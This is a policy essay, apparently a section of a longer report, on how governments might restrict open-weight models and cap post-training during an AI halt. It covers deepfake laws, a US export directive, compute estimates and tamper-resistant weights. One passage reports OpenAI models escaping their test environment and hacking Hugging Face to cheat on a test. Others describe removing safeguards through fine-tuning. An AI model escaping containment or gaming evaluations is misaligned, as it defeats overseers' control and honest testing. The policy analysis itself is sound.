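The UK has gone further and made it a crime merely to possess some models. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for creating child abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Training a LoRA adapter on abuse images would seem to be a clear case of this offence. The offence would not cover an ordinary image model just because someone could misuse it.

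The offence therefore covers post-training that a person does alone at home, at any scale. The UK government planned defences for intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. It also planned a power to let approved organisations possess the models for testing, because a safety researcher who obtained one could otherwise be committing a crime.

A similar offence covers generators of fake intimate images of adults. *Purported intimate image generators* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering such a tool. Its opening clause does not include possession, as that of the child abuse offence does, so Parliament appears not to have criminalised merely having a copy.

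It is too early to know whether either offence has changed what people do. In late August, the official text of *Sexual offences and offenders*, the part of the Act containing section 72, still marked that section "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the adult offence in October.

The EU may add its own criminal law. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international network of hotlines for reporting abuse material, describes a provisional agreement in June on new criminal rules that address AI systems designed or adapted to make child abuse images. The EU must still formally adopt the rules, and each member state must then put them into national law.

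### How far the comparison holds

Deepfake models are much easier to make and hide than the models a halt would target. An adapter that imitates one person's face fits on a phone, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro needs more memory than 16 H100s have. Most people who use a model that large depend on a cloud company or another business, and governments can regulate those companies.

A single remaining copy of a deepfake model is a serious failure, because one image can injure its victim. A halt, by contrast, is meant to slow the growth of general capability, so it might succeed even if some people evaded it.

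In other ways, deepfake models are easier to restrict. Their output is often illegal in itself and victims can report it, whereas extra reinforcement learning on a coding model has no victim who would notice. Police can also infer the purpose of an abuse-image generator from its training data. An inspector who finds thousands of coding tasks learns much less, because a company serving ordinary customers and a project trying to reach the frontier could both use them. Hardly anyone defends the models that UK law forbids people to possess, while millions of people have lawful uses for open-weight language models.

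### The June directive against two closed models

The United States acted against two language models in 2026, but both were closed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The department was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way to get round the models' restrictions on helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

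According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the US government had never before put export controls on an AI model, only on the chips used to train one. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have covered some model weights. By 1 July the department had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

The directive worked because Anthropic had not published Fable 5's weights. A single order to the company cut off every user, including those who were entitled to access. If Anthropic had published the weights, downloaded copies would have kept working despite the order.

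The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Qwen a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser see both releases as responses to the US action. But Z.ai must have trained its model well before the directive, so the directive is more likely to have influenced the timing and advertising than the decision to build it.

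The order also affected people the government presumably did not consider a threat. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite an estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US laboratories were born abroad. A ban on foreign nationals would bar those who are not US citizens or permanent residents from accessing models they had helped to build.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

By July, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, which came close to the leading closed models on several tests, and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and "Entity List designations", according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

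Americans need a licence to export certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories the year before, which would in effect have barred US companies from using their models without a licence. But the list mainly restricts exports to a listed company. Many companies would avoid a listed laboratory to be safe, but it is hard to see how a listing would stop someone from downloading its weights from an unrelated website.

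The accusation of distillation was disputed. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also thought people overstated its effect. If they are right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers less than the White House hoped.

US companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. Uren reports that a source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic denied ever supporting one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted the government to control exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or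 closed. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, also opposed a blanket ban.

Anthropic's proposal could still keep some weights private. In June, Amodei had endorsed mandatory tests before release and letting the government block unsafe models. A closed model that failed could pass later with better safeguards, but passing would be harder for an open-weight model because users can remove its safeguards. If regulators took that into account, the same written rule would block more open releases than closed ones.

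China was considering its own limits. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it wanted, but it had allowed the releases up to Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not think they posed an unacceptable risk.

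Webster gives several reasons for that tolerance. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and challenge the high prices of US companies. They also help Chinese start-ups that don't have enough chips to serve customers and train the next model at the same time. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would change Beijing's mind, because the government controls domestic internet platforms closely. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests would be more likely to change it.

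As of early December, neither government appears to have enacted a restriction on publishing, downloading or training open-weight language models. In late October, US lawyers were still discussing a licensing system for weights as a possibility. Companies kept releasing open-weight models despite the threats, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. Some companies may have delayed or cancelled a model without announcing it.

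### Security, competition and research

The best argument for restricting open weights is that publication is permanent. A company can suspend a closed model when something goes wrong, but any decision based on an open model's risks has to come before its release. An incident in July shows what may be at stake. While OpenAI was testing some of its models with their safeguards switched off, the models broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Uren expects open-weight models to have similar hacking ability before long because they are only months behind the frontier, and cites research showing that people can remove their safeguards quickly.

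The same incident also supports the case for open weights. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the models could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending sensitive data to another company. Open weights helped the defender here, but one case does not show whether they help defenders more than attackers overall.

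The argument from competition and national autonomy is that other countries will not want to depend on a service that the US government can switch off overnight. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already base national AI models on Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the share going to Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Nearly all of that growth must have had causes other than the June directive, such as low prices and better models. But because of that growth, a ban would now disrupt many businesses, and governments outside the United States and China would have reason to oppose one.

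Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that denying China technology backfires. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls, and they think the controls may have pushed Chinese companies towards cheaper, open models. The evidence is weak, because nobody knows how fast the gap would have closed without the controls. But Webster's point about start-ups that lack chips suggests that the controls gave some of them a reason to publish their weights.

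Independent safety research also needs open models, because researchers outside the AI companies can examine and retrain a model's weights only if someone publishes them. Some work on verifying a halt depends on this access. Gargiulo and Kulp, for instance, tested their power-cable sensor on 17 open-weight models. A ban on possessing such models would stop this research unless the ban had exemptions like those in the UK's law on abuse-image generators. A cap on post-training would do much less damage, because researchers could keep the existing models and run small experiments on them.

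### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a company could use the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to challenge a ban on publishing weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

The closest precedents concern encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that weights are also information that researchers publish and study. The government could reply that people download weights to run them, and that nobody can read them as an explanation. Even if weights are speech, a court could uphold a sufficiently narrow restriction that targets what a model does rather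 than any idea it expresses.

Licensing raises a further problem because it stops publication in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to prevent a showing, and bear the burden of proof. A licensing system for weights could copy these rules by giving the agency a short deadline and making it justify a refusal to a judge. MIRI's draft treaty sets no deadline for approving a training run, and the United States would invite a legal challenge if it used the same procedure for publishing weights. Putting the rule in a treaty would not solve the problem, since US courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

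Some parts of a halt would be easier to defend in court than others. A limit on how many operations a company may perform is probably the easiest, because it regulates the use of machines and doesn't restrict what anyone may publish. A ban on publishing weights is harder to defend. The draft treaty also bans publishing or teaching research, which is the hardest part to defend because a scientific paper is plainly speech.

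The EU acknowledges in its regulation that banning deepfake systems interferes with freedom of expression, but justifies the ban by its narrow scope. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. A limit on training general-purpose models would need a different justification, because it would also prevent a great deal of harmless work.

### Restricting companies and restricting private owners

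Most of these measures restrict companies or websites. Only the UK's criminal offences clearly extend to someone training a model alone.

| Measure | Whom it restricts | Effect on private training or possession | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai's ban on deepfakes of real people | Users of the site | None | In force since 2025 |
| EU ban on deepfake and abuse-image systems | Providers and professional users | Little | In force since 2 December |
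| UK offence for child-abuse image generators | Everyone | Both are crimes | Enacted, but not yet in force in late August |
| UK offence for fake intimate image generators | Anyone who makes or supplies one | Making one is a crime, but possession apparently is not | Enacted, with police guidance since October |
| US directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | None, because the weights are closed | Reversed for Fable 5 |
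| Sanctions or Entity List action against Chinese laboratories | Mainly companies that deal with them | Little | Threatened, with no sign of adoption |

A government that wanted to limit the use of strong open-weight models could start by ordering hosting sites to remove the weights and forbidding cloud companies to offer the models or other businesses to build products on them. Large companies would probably comply within days, as Anthropic did in June. Most customers would then lose convenient access. Under such rules, Cursor, for example, could not have sold Composer 2 openly. Someone with their own chips and a saved copy of the weights could keep running the models.

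A ban on private possession would require far more intrusive enforcement. The UK factsheet describes a power for customs officers at the border to make people unlock their devices so that software can search for child abuse material. Many people accept such searches because the material is so harmful and has no lawful use for an ordinary owner. To find copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a government would have to search the storage of universities, businesses and private homes. The file fits on one consumer hard drive and was legal when its owner downloaded it.

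## Would a limit that some people evade still slow AI progress?

A limit on post-training would probably slow progress even if some people evaded it, because most companies would obey and the evaders would have far fewer chips. How much it would slow progress depends on whether research still needs large experiments, whether AI agents can replace the researchers who stop, and which rule is chosen. A cap on training runs alone would weaken over time, because people could still find methods that get more capability out of the runs it allows.

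### How much research would continue

Scher expects that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level if an agreement made the research illegal, because people and companies usually obey criminal law, investors avoid illegal projects, and banned research would carry a stigma. The estimate is informal, and Scher says it is speculative and depends on how credible the enforcement is.

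Past behaviour gives the estimate some support. Anthropic switched off two models for every customer after a single government order, while individuals kept their copies of banned deepfake models. Only an organisation can do post-training on the scale of Composer 2, since finishing it in 90 days would take between 2,300 and 53,000 H100s. A company pays for such a run by selling the model, and it could not openly sell an illegal one.

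A 90% fall in effort would not necessarily mean a 90% fall in progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Research computing here means the chips used for experiments. The next table applies the formula to a halt. The last column gives the time methods would need to become ten times more efficient, assuming that they now become six times more efficient each year. After a tenfold improvement, a run small enough to go unreported under MIRI's draft treaty could do what a run at the post-training cap does today.

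| Labour left | Research computing left | Speed of progress | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 100% | 28% | 4.6 years |
| 1% | 100% | 8% | 16 years |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 13 years |
| 100%, because AI agents replace people | 10% | 35% | 3.6 years |
| 100%, because AI agents replace people | 1% | 13% | 10 years |

Even the weakest of these halts would nearly triple the time. But the formula describes companies that were growing, and nobody has tested it on a field that suddenly lost most of its people or chips. The people who carried on might also be unusually effective, since a secret state project could hire some of the best researchers and give them plenty of computing power.

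### Methods that work better at scale

Limits on computing would slow research more if researchers can identify good methods only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of past efficiency gains in pre-training. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

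Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 7.9 times less computing at one level of error to 29 times less at a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs.

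This suggests that a fixed cap might lose its effect more slowly than past rates imply. Training budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress in methods may have come from using existing methods in ever larger runs. A cap on run size would stop that part of the progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the sixfold yearly rate, had data too sparse to test whether progress depends on scale.

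The finding gives less support to the specific limits in MIRI's draft. The 2023 budget in the extrapolation is barely above the draft's reporting threshold, so even unreported runs could use nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Their experiments also used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and left out reinforcement learning (RL).

For RL, the best evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing training methods and found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the computing C increases:

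R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before training, A is the ceiling that the rate approaches, C_mid is the amount of compute that produces half the total gain, and B determines how steeply the rate climbs.

Methods with low ceilings can look better in short trials. Suppose one method has a ceiling of 0.52 and makes half its gain by 2,000 chip-hours, while another has a ceiling of 0.61 but takes 4,000 chip-hours to make half its gain. With R₀ at 0 and B at 1, the first method leads by 0.17 to 0.12 after 1,000 chip-hours, but the second leads by 0.56 to 0.50 after 50,000. A team that could run only the short trial would choose the wrong method. The two ceilings are real figures from Khatri and colleagues, who raised theirs from 0.52 to 0.61 by using higher numerical precision in the last part of the model.

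Khatri and colleagues also found that, with stable methods, the first half of a run predicted the second half well, so researchers can estimate a ceiling without reaching it. Their standard comparison used 8,000 chip-hours to predict the result at 16,000. They used Nvidia GB200s, which are faster than H100s. Sixteen GB200s could do the first 8,000 chip-hours in three weeks but would need almost three years for the whole study. A small group could therefore test a few ideas properly but could not search through many.

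### What people have discovered on eight chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured the computing resources that researchers used to develop successful methods. It lists 36 pre-training innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two leading open-weight models of their time. For each innovation, Barnett used the original publication to add up the FLOP of every model its researchers trained and calculate the speed of their hardware.

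About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although testing some of them required many chips. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

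The transformer is in the half that small groups could have developed. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips much slower than H100s. So the innovation whose benefits Gundlach and colleagues found to depend most on scale already looked good in a small experiment.

Barnett's figures are too low in some respects because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests of whether it still worked in larger models. They also leave out whatever closed laboratories have kept secret. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise, and could probably have made many of the same discoveries with fewer. The study counts every innovation equally, so it doesn't show what share of the progress would still have happened under a limit. It also excludes post-training, where experiments have usually needed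 less computing power.

Publication would make small discoveries more useful. Once one group publishes a method, everyone else can use it for free, so a ban that stops 99 groups out of 100 could still fail to keep a method from spreading. But combining methods brings less than their separate effects suggest. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have saved a factor of 21.7 if those effects had multiplied, but together they saved a factor of 7.9. To apply a collection of published methods to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, an evader would also still need a cluster larger than the draft allows outside monitored sites.

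### AI agents as researchers

Scher's estimate is about people, but AI agents are taking over part of their work. Agents can already post-train small models by themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

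METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli argues that the true share is below 50%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips then account for part of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research computing would still slow a laboratory that had unlimited AI labour. The last two rows of the table above describe that case. If agents did all the lost work but only a tenth of the chips were left, progress would run at about a third of its earlier speed.

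The answer depends on how far labour can substitute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing for experiments, computing to run AI agents, and data as possible bottlenecks. At one extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental computing alone drives better methods, so extra researchers of any kind would make no difference. At the other extreme, very capable agents could work out which ideas are good with hardly any experiments. Scher notes that earlier studies differ on how severe the computing bottleneck is.

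Agents also need chips to run on. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would have to divide them between running agents and training experiments, so a small cluster would be less productive than one would expect from the number of available agents. A secret data centre with thousands of chips could do both with hardly any staff who might report it.

### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere. Both estimates are for reaching the existing frontier, and going beyond it could take longer.

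Open weights probably shorten the second delay. A company in a third country can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and start from there, so it needs only enough chips for post-training, not for training a frontier model from scratch. It would need a data centre, but Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The draft treaty's main countermeasure is to stop selling AI chips to countries that don't join. That would work better against a country that has few chips when the halt begins than against one that has stockpiled them.

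AI progress outside the limit's reach would spread. If a company there published a stronger model, people everywhere could download it and post-train it up to the cap.

### Do released models set a ceiling?

Limits on how far a released model can be improved could justify accepting open weights during a halt only if new releases stopped and methods stayed the same. In the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, gains shrink as the success rate nears its ceiling, but the curve applies to a fixed model, method and set of tasks. INTELLECT-2 is a practical example of small gains. Its base model had already been through extensive RL, and two more weeks of RL raised its score on a mathematics test by about two points.

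A stronger base model can reach a higher level of performance through post-training, and it usually reaches any given level sooner. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that a large mixture-of-experts model in the study by Khatri and colleagues matched the performance of a model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the RL computing. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more efficiently, though the advantage levelled off among the largest. With equal computing, the model with 32 billion parameters was ahead of the largest one at first because it could complete more training steps.

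A ban on large training runs would not prevent all new releases. Under MIRI's draft, developers could still pre-train models with up to 10^24 FLOP. They also have closed models they trained before the halt. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 31 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index Raschka used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, the latest well ahead of Fable 5.2. If Anthropic published the weights of any of these models, or someone stole and published them, the ceiling would rise without any new training. A government that relied on the ceiling would therefore have to control the publication of weights and require laboratories to protect them.

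Methods have also improved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. An estimate of the ceiling based on GPT-4o's abilities in mid-2024 would have been far too low. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. Nobody knows how to tell whether a comparable discovery remains.

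### Can a developer publish weights that resist training?

If developers could publish weights that nobody could train further, releases could continue without giving anyone a new starting point. They can't yet do this reliably. Most research aims more narrowly to stop people from removing a model's safeguards or restoring dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

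*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest results. The researchers tested ten earlier defences on a model with 8 billion parameters, using a test of hazardous biology knowledge. All ten failed against ordinary fine-tuning once the researchers varied its settings. One of the more resistant models, whose developers had filtered the hazardous material out of its training data, scored above 60% after about 126 training steps, which take a few minutes.

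Their own method changes a model's weights so that it gives nearly the same answers but breaks down when someone tries to train it. Applying it to a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds. At strong enough settings, every attempt at ordinary fine-tuning in their biology tests ruined the model before it learned the material. Those settings changed the model's scores on standard tests by no more than about one point. They also tried the method on Stable Diffusion, the base of many deepfake models, after removing its ability to produce nudity. Fine-tuning restored nudity in about 119 of 205 images without the defence, in 62 with the best earlier defence, and in none with theirs.

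Rosati and colleagues then proved that an expert can undo this kind of protection, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training. Their method of protection might deter casual users and prevent accidents, but a company able to train a trillion-parameter model could hire such an expert.

Other recent work is also discouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common test, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, because earlier studies used attacks and measures too different for their results to be compared. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that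 existing safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user can make.

Even a perfect defence could not protect models that are already public, and it would not stop anyone from training an unprotected model on a protected model's answers. A defence that blocked all training would also prevent the hospital in the earlier example from adapting a model to its own records, which even MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

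### How delay changes the answer

Barnett's *The Closing Window* considers 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Political failures, such as weak enforcement or a refusal to accept inspections, are reversible. The spread of chips to untracked owners and advances in distributed training are difficult to reverse. Better training methods and the release of dangerous weights are almost impossible to undo, because nobody can make people forget a method or prove that every copy of the weights is gone.

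Delaying a limit on post-training would weaken it more than delaying a limit on building data centres, because post-training depends heavily on methods and weights. If open-weight models kept trailing closed ones by about four months, a halt that began in two years would leave the public with models about as capable as the closed models of 20 months from now, along with every training method published before the halt.

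Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train has made some people think it is already too late. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing and suggested that unmonitored clusters might already be dangerous. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models could still have exceeded that amount.

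The fear seems premature, but perhaps only by a few years. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Doing equivalent work in one year would require methods 200 times more efficient. At a past rate of improvement of sixfold a year, reaching that efficiency would take about three years. At the highest estimate, sixtyfold a year, it would take about 16 months. If a halt slowed progress in methods to 28% of its earlier speed, the three years would become more than ten.

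A cap might obstruct more research in the future than it would now. Barnett's 2025 study found that the computing used to develop new methods was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10^24 FLOP. However, the trend reflects how much computing well-supplied laboratories chose to use, and they might manage with much less.

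*The Closing Window* recommends acting early because there is no reliable sign of a point of no return. Governments could begin with low-cost steps that don't commit them to a halt, such as requiring new chips to report their location and steering small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of owning them. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, but these steps would also help a government that only wanted to enforce export controls. The paper does not resolve the problem that, without a clear sign, a government could pay for these measures and still not know whether it had acted in time.

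### Four ways to limit post-training

The designs below all assume that a treaty already caps the pre-training of new models at 10^24 FLOP.

| Design | What it would stop | What it would miss | Whom it would burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on post-training | Only new large base models | All further training of released models, including runs like Composer 2 | Companies that pre-train large models |
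| Cap on large runs only | Openly run projects above 10^23 FLOP | Small efficient runs, long projects split into short runs, and better methods | Companies and laboratories that train on large clusters |
| Cap plus duties on services | Also splitting a project among jobs or accounts at one provider | Training on privately owned chips or through services abroad | Also service providers and all their customers, mostly through identity checks |
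| Ban on method research | Most open work on better training methods | Secret research on small clusters, and large runs that use old methods | Researchers, students, universities and journals |

Leaving post-training unlimited would make it the obvious way around the treaty. Companies could no longer compete on new base models, so they would use their computing power for RL on old ones. The estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Cursor used for Composer 2 would be legal, although it is 18 times what anyone could use to train a new model. Leaving post-training unlimited would spare everyone who fine-tunes a model from extra rules, but a cap would also spare nearly all of them.

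A cap on large runs would affect few organisations at first and would prevent the most expensive projects. Its main weakness is that it would become less effective every year. It also would not stop the $20 *s1* run, and a company could train a model up to the cap several times in a row unless the treaty added those runs together.

Duties on fine-tuning services would give governments the records they need to add those runs together. They would also cover the fine-tuning of closed models, which rules on open weights leave out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one such model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. A job that small would fall below any FLOP limit, so a service would have to test the finished model. Such tests burden small customers most, relative to the size of their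 jobs, which is a reason to keep the tests short and automatic for jobs below a certain size.

Only a ban on method research would slow the rate at which a cap loosens. If the ban cut research labour to a tenth and left research computing unchanged, the formula above suggests that today's largest legal post-training run would stay above the reporting threshold for 4.6 years instead of 1.3. But the ban would also restrict people who pose little danger, such as the student with a new RL algorithm, and in the United States it would face the strongest free-speech objections of the four. Without a cap, the ban would still let Cursor repeat its training on a larger scale with widely known methods.
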